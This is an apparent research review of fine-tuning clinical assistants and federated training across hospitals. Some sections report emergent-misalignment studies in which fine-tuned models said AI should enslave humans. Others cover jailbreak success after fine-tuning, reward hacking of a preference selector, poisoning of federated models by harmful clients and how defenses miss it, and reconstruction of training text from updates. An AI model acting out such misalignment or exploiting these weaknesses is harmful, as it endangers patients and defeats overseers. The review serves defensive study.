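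The rating scheme covers overconfidence and unlicensed medical practice as well as harmful advice and misinformation, so this result doesn't mean that most of the doctors gave dangerous advice. A doctor who knows the patient may reasonably write "this is a sinus infection, start the antibiotic", but a model that writes the same sentence is making an overconfident diagnosis without a license. Good records can therefore be bad training examples, as in the study by Seegmiller and colleagues, where models learned from the replies to leave out contingency plans. Here, a reader who knew what to look for could find the problem before training.

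### When bad advice spreads to other subjects

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior on subjects that the training data never mention. In *Emergent Misalignment*, the paper that named this effect, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. On a set of unrelated questions, the resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, saying for example that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. In a control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for the flawed code for a computer security class, and the effect disappeared. The code was the same, so the model must have learned something about the assistant's apparent intentions.

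Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice, or reckless advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of their models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and the effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion weights. A single LoRA adapter in which $B$ has one column and $A$ has one row was enough to cause it, so an adapter's small size is a poor guide to how much behavior it can change.

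In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI traced the effect to activation patterns they describe as personas. The strongest is a "toxic persona", which is also active when a model processes quotations from morally questionable characters. On this account, a character who gives bad advice is easier for the model to learn than bad advice confined to one subject. Fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples restored normal behavior.

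A hospital seems unlikely to cause emergent misalignment by accident if it trains on ordinary records, although there appears to be no published test on real clinical messages. These experiments used deliberately wrong advice, and in the OpenAI work a quarter to three-quarters of the examples had to be wrong before the effect appeared, depending on the subject. Real messages contain mistakes, but rarely that many. The 72% of HealthCareMagic answers that failed the safety rating are not comparable to deliberately wrong advice, because an overconfident doctor is still trying to help. An overseer who has the model can check for emergent misalignment without any patient data, since the questions that reveal it have nothing to do with medicine. If the three hospitals share an assistant, one hospital's bad records could affect all of them.

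### What an institution can do on site

An institution can keep the fine-tuned weights close to the original ones, which requires no safety examples and doesn't require anyone to read the records. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* that limiting how far the weights move also limits the loss of safety, by an amount that depends on how sensitive the model is to changes around its original weights. In their experiments, the model also learned less of the new task under this limit.

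RefusalGuard restricts less. It leaves the base weights alone and learns small edits to the activations, with a penalty on any edit that moves along the refusal directions:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|P(\tilde h - h)\big\|^2$$

Here $h$ is an activation before the edit and $\tilde h$ is the same activation after it. $P$ keeps only the part of the change along the refusal directions, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With the penalty, attack success in the MedQA experiment was 4% to 5%, compared with 33% to 38% for the ordinary adapter. Accuracy on the exam questions was 77.5% instead of 79.2%. The hospital measures the refusal directions in the original model before training, so nobody needs to read patients' messages for this either.

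GradShield looks for the records that do the damage. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, give each training record $x$ a score:

$$\text{score}(x) = g\big(\nabla_\theta L(\theta_0, x)\big)\cdot \nabla_\theta S$$

Here $L$ is the training loss on the record, $\theta_0$ denotes the original weights, and $g$ turns the gradient into the training method's update. $S$ measures how much more likely the model is to begin its answer to a harmful request with "I" (as in "I cannot") than with "Sure". Training moves the weights against the gradient of the loss, so a high score means that training on this record would make "Sure" more likely. The method drops the highest-scoring records and trains again. Scoring takes about as much computation as one pass of training over the data, and no person has to read the records.

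Hu and colleagues report attack success rates below 6% throughout. But they mixed ordinary data with deliberately harmful examples, which are easier to find than a hospital's well-meant replies. A hospital should still have somebody check what the filter removes. If it removes mostly messages about overdoses, the assistant will lose training examples for the cases in which patients most need a good answer.

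Adding safety examples to the training data is the best-known remedy, but its results are mixed. Zhang and colleagues report that it doesn't reliably preserve safety. Chen and colleagues' theory suggests this is because the protection depends on how closely the added examples resemble the provider's own safety data, which the provider may never have released. The hospital can use public safety examples without reading any patient charts, but those examples may cover the wrong risks.

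Shi and colleagues had better results with examples made from the same kind of consultation. They varied the share of training that came from this safer set and measured how often the model's answers to patients were safe. They also scored medical ability on HealthBench, which grades answers against criteria written by physicians. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Share of safer examples | Safe answers | Medical ability |
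|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 19.9 |
| Half | 55.6% | 21.3 |
| All | 74.7% | 19.8 |

Qwen3-8B followed the same pattern, with safe answers rising from 69.7% to 86.3%. Training only on doctors' unscreened replies produced almost no more medical ability than training only on the safer examples. If that holds for hospital messages, the teaching hospital could discard many of its 100,000 messages and lose little medical ability.

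The safer set came partly from bilevel data selection, which learns how much weight each training example deserves. It needs a small trusted set and a large pool of candidates $z_1, \dots, z_N$ with weights $w_i$:

$$\min_{w}\; L_{\text{trusted}}\big(\theta^*(w)\big), \qquad \theta^*(w) = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\ell(\theta; z_i)$$

The inner problem, on the right, trains a model on the weighted candidates. The outer problem adjusts the weights so that this model does well on the trusted examples. The method approximates the solution, because an exact one would require retraining the model after every adjustment. It trains a little on both sets, lowers the weights of candidates to which the model still assigns low probability, and repeats. An added term stops a few candidates from receiving most of the weight. In a test on general data without this term, 5% of the candidates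 held 42% of the weight.

Keeping the best 80% of 25,000 candidates raised Llama's share of safe answers from 57.3% to 69.3%, and Qwen's from 79.8% to 85.6%. Dropping a random fifth of the candidates also raised Llama's share, to 62.9%. Careful selection added about six points over random removal for Llama and four for Qwen. The method ran on one graphics card in seven to nine hours, which a community hospital could afford.

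Finding time for clinicians to review the data is harder. The trusted set contained 25,000 answers rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol and then reviewed by clinicians. At one minute each, the review would take more than 400 hours, and the community hospital has only 20,000 messages in total. A hospital using this method would also need either its own capable model to rewrite the answers or an agreement covering patients' data with the company that runs the rewriting model. A smaller trusted set might be enough, but these results don't show how small it could be. The method could also penalize the farming hospital's pesticide messages, since a model may assign them a low probability simply because they are rare.

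An institution can also put a filter in front of the model, which doesn't require anyone to read the training data. In tests by Li and colleagues, Llama-Guard-3-1B blocked 98.6% of the dangerous questions and about 7% of ordinary clinical ones. But a blocked patient receives only a refusal, even if they have just taken too many pills and need to know whom to call. With the filter in place, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score for safe and useful answers fell from 96.2 to 1.3.

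| Remedy | Does someone have to read the records? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping weights close to the original | No | The model learns less |
| RefusalGuard | No | Protects refusals only |
| GradShield | No, but someone should check what it drops | Tested mainly on planted harmful data |
| Public safety examples | No | May not match the institution's risks |
| Safety examples made from local records | Yes, to write or review them | Staff time |
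| Bilevel selection | Yes, for the trusted set; no, for the candidates | Staff time; may drop rare cases |
| Input filter | No | Bare refusals, including to harmless questions |

RefusalGuard and GradShield define safety by whether the model still refuses. The message assistant should rarely refuse anything, but it has to flag the message about the numb arm. Fine-tuning could make it stop doing so without changing any of its refusals. To protect that behavior, somebody has to write or choose examples of it.

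### Evidence from schools

No published study appears to compare a model's safety before and after training on pupils' chats or schoolwork. The nearest evidence comes from GSM8K, a public set of grade-school math problems. After Asif and Mohammadi Amiri trained two models on it, harmful requests succeeded 34% to 39% of the time with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 39% to 46% with the smaller Gemma-2-2B. The problems contain nothing unsafe, so a district could weaken its AI tutor's refusals even if it trained the tutor only on arithmetic.

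Training on real chats could cause other problems. If earlier tutors often gave pupils the answer, the new one would learn to do the same. If pupils mention suicide in only a handful of a year's chats, the model trains on thousands of examples of carrying on with the homework and almost none of alerting an adult, so it may not learn to alert one. The attack benchmarks would not detect this failure, because the pupil is not asking for anything harmful.

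## How does federated fine-tuning work, and how good are the models it produces?

Federated learning would let the three hospitals train one message assistant together without any messages leaving the hospital that holds them. Each hospital trains the model on its own records and sends only the changes to the model to a server, which combines them. In published tests, the combined model usually beats one trained at a single site and comes close to one trained on pooled records. But those tests used simulated federations and measured how well models answered exam questions or extracted facts from notes, not how they behave toward patients.

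### One round of federated averaging

The standard method is federated averaging. *AFLoRA* (2025) describes the basic version for LoRA adapters, in which each round has four steps:

1. The server sends the current shared adapter to every client, meaning every hospital taking part. Each client already has a frozen copy of the base model.
2. Each client trains the adapter on its own records for a set number of steps.
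3. Each client sends its trained adapter back to the server.
4. The server averages the adapters, weighting each by the client's number of records, and the next round starts from the result.

The averaging step is

$$\phi_{\text{new}} = \sum_{k=1}^{M} \frac{n_k}{n_1 + \dots + n_M}\,\phi_k$$

where $\phi_k$ stands for the adapter weights from client $k$, $n_k$ is its number of records, and $M$ is the number of clients.

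Suppose the teaching hospital trains on 6,000 messages, the community hospital on 3,000 and the farming hospital on 1,000. During local training, one adapter weight rises by 0.2 at the teaching hospital and by 0.1 at the community hospital. At the farming hospital, where patients write about pesticides, it falls by 0.5. All three started from the same value, so the server is in effect averaging the changes:

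$$0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times (-0.5) = 0.10$$

The weight goes up because the other two hospitals' corrections together outweigh the farming hospital's, even though the farming hospital made the largest one. If the hospitals used all 122,000 of their messages, the farming hospital's share of the average would drop below 2% and the average would be 0.17.

Pooling the records would not have helped. If every hospital takes a single training step on all its records before the server averages, the result is the same as one step on the pooled records. The farming hospital's correction is outweighed because every message counts equally, wherever it is stored. Counting every hospital equally would make the average −0.07, but 1,000 messages would then outweigh 9,000. Looking at one weight may also exaggerate the damage, because pesticide messages could mostly change weights that the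 other hospitals' messages barely affect. The average would then shrink the correction without reversing it, and later rounds could build it up again.

In practice, hospitals take many local training steps per round to communicate less often, and their adapters diverge during those steps. Exchanging adapters takes little data. In *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter of 42 million numbers for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion. With two sites, all the exchanges came to 1.25 gigabytes, compared with 239 for the full model. Training needed about 14 gigabytes of graphics memory, which one consumer card can provide, so the community hospital could take part.

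### Why averaging adapters introduces an error

A LoRA adapter changes the model by the product $BA$, but the server usually averages the $B$ matrices and the $A$ matrices separately. For example, suppose two hospitals of equal size have adapters in which each matrix is a single number. One hospital has $B = 1$ and $A = 2$, and the other has $B = 3$ and $A = 4$. Their changes to the model are 2 and 12, which average to 7. The server averages $B$ to 2 and $A$ to 3, so the combined adapter changes the model by 6.

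The discrepancy arises because multiplying the averages also multiplies one hospital's $B$ by the other's $A$. *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) calls these products "chimeric" because no hospital trained those two matrices together. The error disappears if the hospitals have the same $A$ or the same $B$, and it tends to grow as both matrices differ more between hospitals. *CFLoRA* (2026) adds that the error compounds from round to round and may get worse with more local training steps.

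There are several remedies:

- **Freezing $A$.** All hospitals keep the same fixed $A$ and train only $B$, so averaging is exact. *FedLoVA* (2026) notes that this can keep the model from reaching the best solution.
- **Averaging the products.** The server multiplies each pair first and averages the results. The average of three small adapters generally needs a larger one to hold it, so the server compresses it and loses some detail. *Federated LoRA Adaptation of BiomedCLIP Across Four International Chest X-Ray Cohorts* (2026) uses this approach for an image model.
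- **Stacking.** The server puts the $B$ matrices side by side and the $A$ matrices on top of one another, and their product is then the exact sum of the hospitals' changes. In the example, $1 \times 2 + 3 \times 4 = 14$, and half of that is 7. *FraQ* (2026) then compresses the stack, which would otherwise grow with every hospital.
- **Sharing only $A$.** Each hospital keeps its own $B$, a method called FedSA-LoRA.

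Li and colleagues compared FedSA-LoRA with their own method at finding medical terms in one set of notes. FedSA-LoRA scored 0.298, and their method scored 0.898. The model scored 0.256 without any training, so FedSA-LoRA barely improved it in that test. A gap this large between the methods may be due more to the test setup than to FedSA-LoRA itself.

The error from separate averaging may matter little in short training runs. Li and colleagues averaged $B$ and $A$ separately for only two rounds, and their model still performed nearly as well as one trained on pooled data.

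### Federated training against the alternatives

Li and colleagues tested models on finding problems, treatments, tests and drugs in clinical notes and on linking related items, such as a drug and its dose. In their main method, Fed-MedLoRA+, the server tests each client's adapter on a few validation notes and gives those that do well more weight in the average. With two sites, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.345 out of 1 at finding items before training, 0.850 after federated training and 0.856 after pooled training. The score for linking items was 0.648 after single-site training and 0.860 after federated training.

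That last comparison probably overstates the benefit of federated learning. The single-site score averages models trained at each site, including models tested on another site's notes. A hospital deciding whether to join would want to know how its own model does on its own patients, and that model should beat the average. A fairer test used notes that none of the models had trained on. After training with three sites, the federated model scored 0.852 at finding items and 0.713 at linking them, compared with 0.756 and 0.659 for the single-site models.

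Adding partners did not always help. When a third site joined, the federated model's score for finding items in the first site's notes fell from 0.850 to 0.803. With pooled training, the score fell less, from 0.856 to 0.840. A new member could therefore leave the teaching hospital with a worse assistant. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) lists unexpected imbalances in accuracy among the method's trade-offs.

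With ten simulated sites and a smaller model, federated training scored 3.9 points lower than pooled training at finding items and 7.5 points lower at linking them. The paper's discussion gives the gap as only about 2 points, but the larger figures come from its results. The researchers created the sites by splitting the data at random, so the sites resembled one another more than real hospitals do.

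A second body of evidence comes from a vendor. Sherpa.ai sells a federated learning platform and used it to run the experiments in *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* (2026). The company split two sets of medical exam questions, MedQA and MedMCQA, among five simulated institutions on one machine. These are some of the results with LoRA:

| Model | Exam | Trained alone | Federated | Pooled |
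|---|---|---|---|---|
| II-Medical-8B | MedQA | 65.9% | 71.4% | 74.0% |
| II-Medical-8B | MedMCQA | 59.3% | 74.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MedQA | 57.9% | 65.1% | 65.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MedMCQA | 54.7% | 71.0% | 68.7% |
| FineMedLM-o1 | MedMCQA | 46.7% | 52.7% | 64.6% |

Across nine models and both exams, federated training beat training alone in all 18 comparisons and pooled training in four. Federated training has no obvious advantage over pooling on exam questions, so those four results probably show how much the scores vary by chance.

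Sherpa.ai made its institutions differ by giving each one a different mix of correct answer letters, which weakens the case against training alone. One institution might see many questions whose answer is C, and a model trained only there could learn to favor C and lose points on the common test. Real hospitals differ in their patients and in how clinicians write, and this setup reproduces neither difference. A federated advantage is still plausible, because each institution had only part of the data, but its measured size depends on the artificial split of answer letters.

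Both studies treated existing medical datasets as separate sites instead of training a model across working hospitals. Most of the notes Li and colleagues used came from real, separate institutions, but the researchers held all of them. Yale New Haven Health supplied 291 sentences from four patients' records, which were used only for testing. *Flow of Knowledge* (2025), which included datasets in different languages, reports better accuracy and fairness across its simulated sites. No published study appears to have fine-tuned a large language model across live hospital sites, where networks fail and each hospital's legal office has its own rules. None of the studies described here used pupils' records.

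They also don't measure safety. The model with the best exam scores in the Sherpa.ai benchmark is a version of II-Medical-8B, the medical model that scored lower than its general counterpart in *JMedEthicBench*. A federation that judged models by exam scores might well choose this model.

### Learning preferences across hospitals

Hospitals can also use federated training to learn from the choices that nurses and doctors make between drafts. The most direct method is federated DPO, in which each hospital trains a model on its own preference pairs with the DPO loss, and the server averages the resulting models.

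Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*, argue that this takes too much computation and works poorly when clients disagree. In their method, FedBis, the hospitals jointly train a selector, a model that picks the better of two answers. The assistant then writes several answers to each of the server's prompts, and the server uses the selector to choose between them and trains the assistant on those choices with DPO. The nurses' original choices stay on site. But this step uses only the server's prompts, so if none of them mentions pesticides, the assistant gets no practice on such messages, however good the selector is.

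Using a single selector can also lead to reward hacking, in which the assistant learns to write answers that the selector overrates. Wu and colleagues' fuller method, FedBiscuit, therefore trains an odd number of selectors, one for each group of clients with similar preferences, and follows the majority vote. Because the groups must be nearly equal in size, three hospitals with three selectors would get one each. The teaching hospital could no longer determine the result by size alone, but the farming hospital's selector would still be outvoted whenever the other two agreed, even on pesticide messages, which those two had not been trained on.

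*Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way around that for models that answer questions about images. Each client trains its own reward model, and a small additional model, the router, decides how much each client's score should count for a particular answer. The router could learn to give the farming hospital's score more weight on pesticide questions. But the clients train the router by federated averaging, with each client weighted by its number of preference pairs, so the farming hospital would have little influence over when its score counted more. Every client also has to download all the others' reward models, and the method assumes an honest server.

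### Whose values win when hospitals disagree?

Clinicians disagree about contingency plans, as Seegmiller and colleagues found. Suppose the server has two drafts of a reply, one with such a plan and one without, and each hospital scores both. The draft with the plan gets 0.9 from the teaching hospital, 0.6 from the community hospital and 0.1 from the farming hospital. The draft without it gets 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. The winner depends on how the server combines the scores:

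| Rule | With the plan | Without the plan | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average weighted by records (6:3:1) | 0.73 | 0.53 | With |
| Plain average | 0.53 | 0.60 | Without |
| Highest score | 0.9 | 0.8 | With |
| Lowest score | 0.1 | 0.5 | Without |
| Majority vote | 2 hospitals | 1 hospital | With |

None of these rules is neutral, so whoever configures the server is making a clinical decision, perhaps without realizing it. The choice of validation notes in Fed-MedLoRA+ has a similar effect. If the notes include no pesticide cases and the farming hospital's loss on them is 0.5 higher than the other hospitals', its share of the average falls from 10% to about 6%.

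Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, compared such rules. They treated countries in a Pew survey of public opinion as clients and trained a model with about 2 billion weights to predict how each country would answer. A single formula covers the highest, lowest and average score:

$$\text{Agg}_\alpha(r) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\alpha r_i}\right)$$

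Here $r_i$ is the score from group $i$ and $N$ is the number of groups. The result approaches the highest score as $\alpha$ becomes very large, the lowest as $\alpha$ becomes very negative, and the plain average as $\alpha$ approaches zero. The researchers added an adaptive rule that gives more influence to groups the model has served badly so far.

Srewa and colleagues conclude that the adaptive rule is consistently the fairest, but their results are less clear. On several measures, all four rules scored 0.99 out of 1 for fairness. In one ranking test, the adaptive rule had the best average score, at 0.61 against 0.58 for plain averaging, but the worst-served country did slightly better under plain averaging, at 0.47 against 0.45. They acknowledge that the countries may not have disagreed enough to show a difference between the rules.

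Kim (2026), in *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models*, simulated sharper conflicts, using 40 clients in four equal groups that differed on whether answers should be elementary or advanced and humorous or serious. One shared reward model predicted the preferences of two groups with more than 60% accuracy and those of the other two with less than 40%, which is worse than guessing. The clients were evenly split on humor, but the two groups whose preferences the model predicted well both preferred humorous answers.

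Kim then let each client fine-tune the shared model on its own preferences. After about ten updates, the fine-tuned model was more accurate for every group than separate models trained for clusters of similar clients. The shared model was also a better starting point than a model trained on pooled data, perhaps because pooling mixes contradictory preferences in the same training batch. So the hospitals may be able to train a model together without settling every disagreement, then adapt it locally. However, Kim tested small reward models, not assistants that write replies.

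### What personal adapters hide

*Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (Jiang and Sarkar, 2026) describes pFedDPO, a method that adapts the model to each client during training. Each client trains a shared base model and a private adapter together on its own preference pairs. The client shares only its updates to the base model, and the adapter never leaves the site.

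The aim is to stop disagreement from slowing down the shared model. Jiang and Sarkar measure disagreement as

$$\kappa^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla L - \nabla L_i\big\|^2$$

which is the average squared distance between the direction in which client $i$'s data push the model and the direction in which all clients' data push it together. In ordinary federated DPO with a fixed step size, the mathematical guarantee includes an error that depends on $\kappa^2$ and does not shrink with longer training. Private adapters can absorb part of the disagreement, though this is not certain if the clients' adapters change the model in very different ways.

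The experiment was tiny, with five clients, 120 preference pairs per client and a model of 82 million weights. Disagreement fell by 85% to 90%, partly because training was progressing anyway. Accuracy averaged about 80%, similar to ordinary federated DPO, but the researchers measured it on the same pairs they had used for training. The results support the claim about smoother training better than any claim that clients get a more suitable model.

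The private adapter is the main difficulty for an overseer. Patients would receive replies from the shared model plus the adapter, but the server has only the shared model, which no hospital uses on its own. Testing only the shared model could miss a great deal, since Turner, Soligo and colleagues caused emergent misalignment with the smallest possible LoRA adapter. An overseer would have to ask each hospital for its adapter or test the complete model on site.

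Keeping the adapter private also loses LoRA's savings in communication, because the client has to send changes to the whole base model. For an 8-billion-weight model like the one Li and colleagues used, each hospital would send about 30 gigabytes per upload.

### What the updates reveal

Even when the messages stay on site, a server can recover much of their text from the updates. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, studied a server that follows the rules but analyzes the updates for private information. The server has the base model and receives each client's gradients, the computed directions for changing the adapter. The researchers used these to reconstruct nearly all the text in batches of up to 128 examples, although many people had assumed that a small adapter reveals little.

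The examples were short public sentences, such as lines from film reviews, and longer patient messages may be harder to recover. The attack also targets an older kind of adapter that adds small layers to the model, and Chen and colleagues caution that it doesn't directly apply to other methods. LoRA may still be vulnerable, though, because *MineGrad* (2026) is about attacks of this type on LoRA fine-tuning. A hospital that sends only the result of many local steps probably reveals less than one that sends the gradient of every batch.

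Secure aggregation addresses the risk from the server by using cryptography to give it the sum of the updates without revealing any single one. In a common design, each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the numbers cancel in the sum.

In the earlier example, the hospitals' weighted changes were 0.12, 0.03 and −0.05. Suppose the teaching and community hospitals agree on 5, the teaching and farming hospitals on −2, and the community and farming hospitals on 7:

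| Hospital | Weighted change | Secret numbers | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 0.12 | + 5 − 2 | 3.12 |
| Community | 0.03 | − 5 + 7 | 2.03 |
| Farming | −0.05 | + 2 − 7 | −5.05 |
| Sum | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

The secret numbers cancel, and the server gets the correct average. A real system does this for every weight in the adapter. It converts the weights to whole numbers and uses arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, so that a masked value looks random. If a hospital loses its connection partway through, its secret numbers no longer cancel. Hospitals can prepare for this by giving one another pieces of their secrets beforehand. If enough hospitals remain connected, they can use those pieces to reconstruct what is missing.

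With only three hospitals, secure aggregation gives each one limited privacy. The teaching hospital knows its own change and receives the average, so it can work out that the other two hospitals' changes add up to −0.02. If it cooperated with the community hospital, they could calculate the farming hospital's change exactly. Secure aggregation also doesn't protect the finished adapter, which may still contain traces of the records. Differential privacy limits those traces by adding noise.

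Secure aggregation also rules out some of the better ways of combining models, because the server can compute only the sum of the hospitals' updates. Freezing $A$ still works, since the server needs only the sum of the $B$ matrices. But stacking needs each hospital's matrices separately, Fed-MedLoRA+ has to test each adapter by itself, and the router of Lu and colleagues needs each hospital's reward model. Li and colleagues leave secure aggregation for future work, so their accuracy figures come from a server that could examine each hospital's adapter.

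### What the overseer loses and keeps

Federated learning takes away most of the power to inspect the data, because no single organization can read everything the assistant learned from.

The overseer can still follow the training, though less closely. The server can save the shared adapter after every round, and testing these versions would show when the assistant stopped writing contingency plans. The server could also test each hospital's adapter to find out whose replies were responsible, unless the hospitals use secure aggregation. Secure aggregation shows the overseer only the combined change, which also makes a harmful member harder to find.

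The overseer's ability to test the finished model is weakened less than its other powers, but testing requires the complete model. The hospitals may decide that the shared adapter reveals too much to release, or add private adapters that the overseer never receives. Each hospital does its own monitoring, so a fault that appears a few times at each site may look like a pattern only to someone who can combine the three logs.

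The hospitals could regain a little of the ability to inspect the training data. Each could count how many of its training replies contain a contingency plan, and secure aggregation could add up the counts without revealing any hospital's count. This works only if each hospital counts honestly and someone thinks to ask for that count.

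## Can a federation tell when one member's data makes the shared model unsafe?

A federation can sometimes detect unsafe training data, but the best published method needs access to each hospital's update and labeled examples of harmful updates in advance. The server receives each hospital's weights but not the text used to train them, so if the community hospital trains on unsafe replies, all three hospitals get a less safe assistant. Most research on this problem is about sabotage, though a hospital is more likely to have exported the wrong messages or failed to check them.

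### Comparing the hospitals' updates

Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, were the first to show that a few clients can undermine the safety of a language model trained in a federation. They trained Llama2-7B in a simulated federation of ten clients. Seven clients trained on ordinary chatbot conversations, and three trained on harmful requests paired with answers that complied. Another model judged the finished model's answers to harmful requests, rating 66% of them safe when the federation had no harmful clients and 26% when it had three. Helpfulness hardly changed, from 4.19 to 4.14 on a ten-point scale, so a federation that checked only the quality of its assistant would have missed the loss of safety.

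Ye and colleagues tried six standard defenses, which compare the clients' updates and reduce the influence of unusual ones. One of them, Krum, gives each update a score and keeps the update with the lowest:

$$\text{score}(u_i) = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} \|u_i - u_j\|^2$$

Here $u_i$ is the update from client $i$, and $\mathcal{N}_i$ contains the $n - f - 2$ updates closest to it, where $n$ is the number of clients and $f$ is the number of harmful ones to guard against. With three hospitals and one harmful member, $n - f - 2$ is zero, so every hospital scores zero and Krum cannot choose between them.

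Another defense, the trimmed mean, drops the $f$ highest and $f$ lowest values for each weight and averages the rest. In the earlier example, the three hospitals changed one weight by 0.2, 0.1 and −0.5. With $f = 1$, the trimmed mean would keep only the 0.1 and discard the farming hospital's correction, even though that hospital was honest and just had different patients.

The defenses barely helped. Ye and colleagues had more success repairing the model after training, when the server fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples that mixed refusals of harmful requests with helpful answers to ordinary ones. The table gives the share of answers judged safe, with the harmless clients' data coming from one of two public collections of chatbot conversations:

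| | LMSYS-Chat | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| No harmful clients | 66% | 43% |
| Three harmful clients | 26% | 12% |
| Best of the six defenses | 28% | 14% |
| Repair with examples from an existing dataset | 44% | 18% |
| Repair with examples the model wrote itself | 73% | 58% |
| Repair with examples from another model | 84% | 82% |

Repair needs only the combined model, so it works with secure aggregation and even when nobody knows which client caused the problem. It also helped when no client was harmful, raising the WildChat score from 43% to 75%. But like RefusalGuard and GradShield, it deals only with refusals, not with whether the model flags a numb arm. A hospital could also undo the repair by fine-tuning the model again.

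Ye and colleagues attribute the failure of the six defenses to harmful and ordinary data moving the weights in similar ways. Ordinary conversations and harmful requests with compliant answers both teach a model to answer directly and in detail. In a separate test with ten clients, they compared each pair of updates and found that the harmful ones did not form a cluster. Krum gave zero weight to two harmless clients in that test.

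The main experiment was also a hard test for the defenses, because most defenses of this kind assume a harmless majority. Only three of the ten clients, chosen at random, took part in each round, so harmful clients would outnumber harmless ones in about 18% of rounds. Three hospitals that all take part in every round would avoid this problem, as long as only one of them has bad data.

### Training a classifier on harmful updates

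Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, got much better results by showing a classifier what harmful updates look like before the federation starts. The classifier takes the changes in the adapter's $B$ matrices in the model's first layer, puts them in one long list and scales the list to length one. From that list, $\tilde{x}$, it computes the probability that the update is malicious:

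$$s = \sigma(a^\top \tilde{x} + c)$$

The numbers in $a$ and $c$ come from training on labeled updates. The classifier flags an update if $s$ is at least 0.8, and the server then gives that client less weight in the average. In the most successful version, the server multiplies the client's weight by $(1-\rho)^7$, where $\rho$ is the share of the client's local training steps that the classifier flagged. If the classifier flagged two of the farming hospital's ten steps, the factor would be 0.21, and the hospital's share of the average would fall from 10% to about 2%. False alarms could therefore nearly remove an honest hospital from the average.

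Tao and colleagues largely repeated the earlier experiment with Llama3.1-8B. With three harmful clients out of ten, 15% of answers were safe, and the best of seven older defenses raised this to 21%. The classifier raised it to 77%, about the same as in a federation with no harmful clients. With Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier raised the share of safe answers from 44% to 97%. Two simpler versions of the method reached 57% and 58% with Qwen, less than the 67% of an older defense called DnC.

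Using the classifier in a real federation would be harder:

- **It needs labeled harmful updates.** Somebody has to produce them by simulating harmful clients beforehand, and Tao and colleagues drew them from the same dataset families that they later used in the test.
- **All clients must start from the same random numbers.** An adapter's $A$ matrix starts out random, and the changes in $B$ depend on it, so a different start produces a different pattern.
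- **It transfers poorly between models.** A federation that switched to a newer base model would probably have to train a new classifier.
- **The updates drift.** As the shared model changes over many rounds, the classifier becomes less reliable.

The two simpler versions deal with drift by fixing each client's rating after 20 of the 100 rounds, so a hospital whose data got worse in round 30 would keep its good rating. These versions also flagged up to 18% of harmless updates in some tests.

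The most successful version flagged almost none. It has each client train a second "shadow" adapter, which is used only for detection and never averaged into the shared model. This raises graphics memory use from 21 to 41 gigabytes. Because the client trains the shadow adapter itself, the server has to trust that both adapters were trained on the same records.

### How far do the findings conflict?

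The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Ye and colleagues tested whether harmful updates stand out when nobody knows which ones are harmful, while Tao and colleagues tested whether a classifier trained on labeled examples can recognize them.

Suppose each update consists of 1,000 numbers that vary randomly from hospital to hospital with a standard deviation of 1, and harmful data raise one of these numbers by 5. The squared distance between two harmless updates is about 2,000, give or take 90. The harmful shift adds only 25, so a method that compares distances would miss it. A classifier trained on labeled examples can learn to use that one number, where a shift of 5 is easy to detect.

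Tao and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The older defenses failed again on Llama, but several helped on Qwen, so whether harmful updates can be detected without labels seems to depend on the model. Ye and colleagues' claim that the updates are indistinguishable is too strong, because they tested only Llama2 and showed only that comparing whole updates with one another did not work for that model.

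There is also reason to doubt the classifier's success, because in its tests harmful updates always came from different datasets than harmless ones. The classifier may have learned to recognize the datasets by their typical topics and answer lengths, rather than to recognize harm. A hospital's messages resemble neither kind of dataset. A fairer test would include clients whose data pairs the same harmful requests with safe answers, and clients with unusual but harmless data, such as the farming hospital.

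Research on ordinary fine-tuning supports part of Ye and colleagues' argument. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the direction in which a model's weights move when it trains on harmful data. When they trained models on harmless instructions, the weights drifted steadily in that direction too. Harmless and harmful updates may therefore differ partly in degree, in which case any cutoff between them would misjudge some hospitals.

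Safety fell unevenly as the model drifted. In one run with Qwen3-8B, the safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 during the early, rapid part of the drift, then dropped below 1 even though the drift had slowed. A federation could test its assistant after a few rounds and find it safe, yet the assistant could still lose most of that safety later.

### Detection against privacy

The classifier requires each hospital's update in readable form, but secure aggregation hides these updates to keep the server from reconstructing training text. The more detailed versions of the classifier also require the update after every local step, so hospitals using them would probably reveal more.

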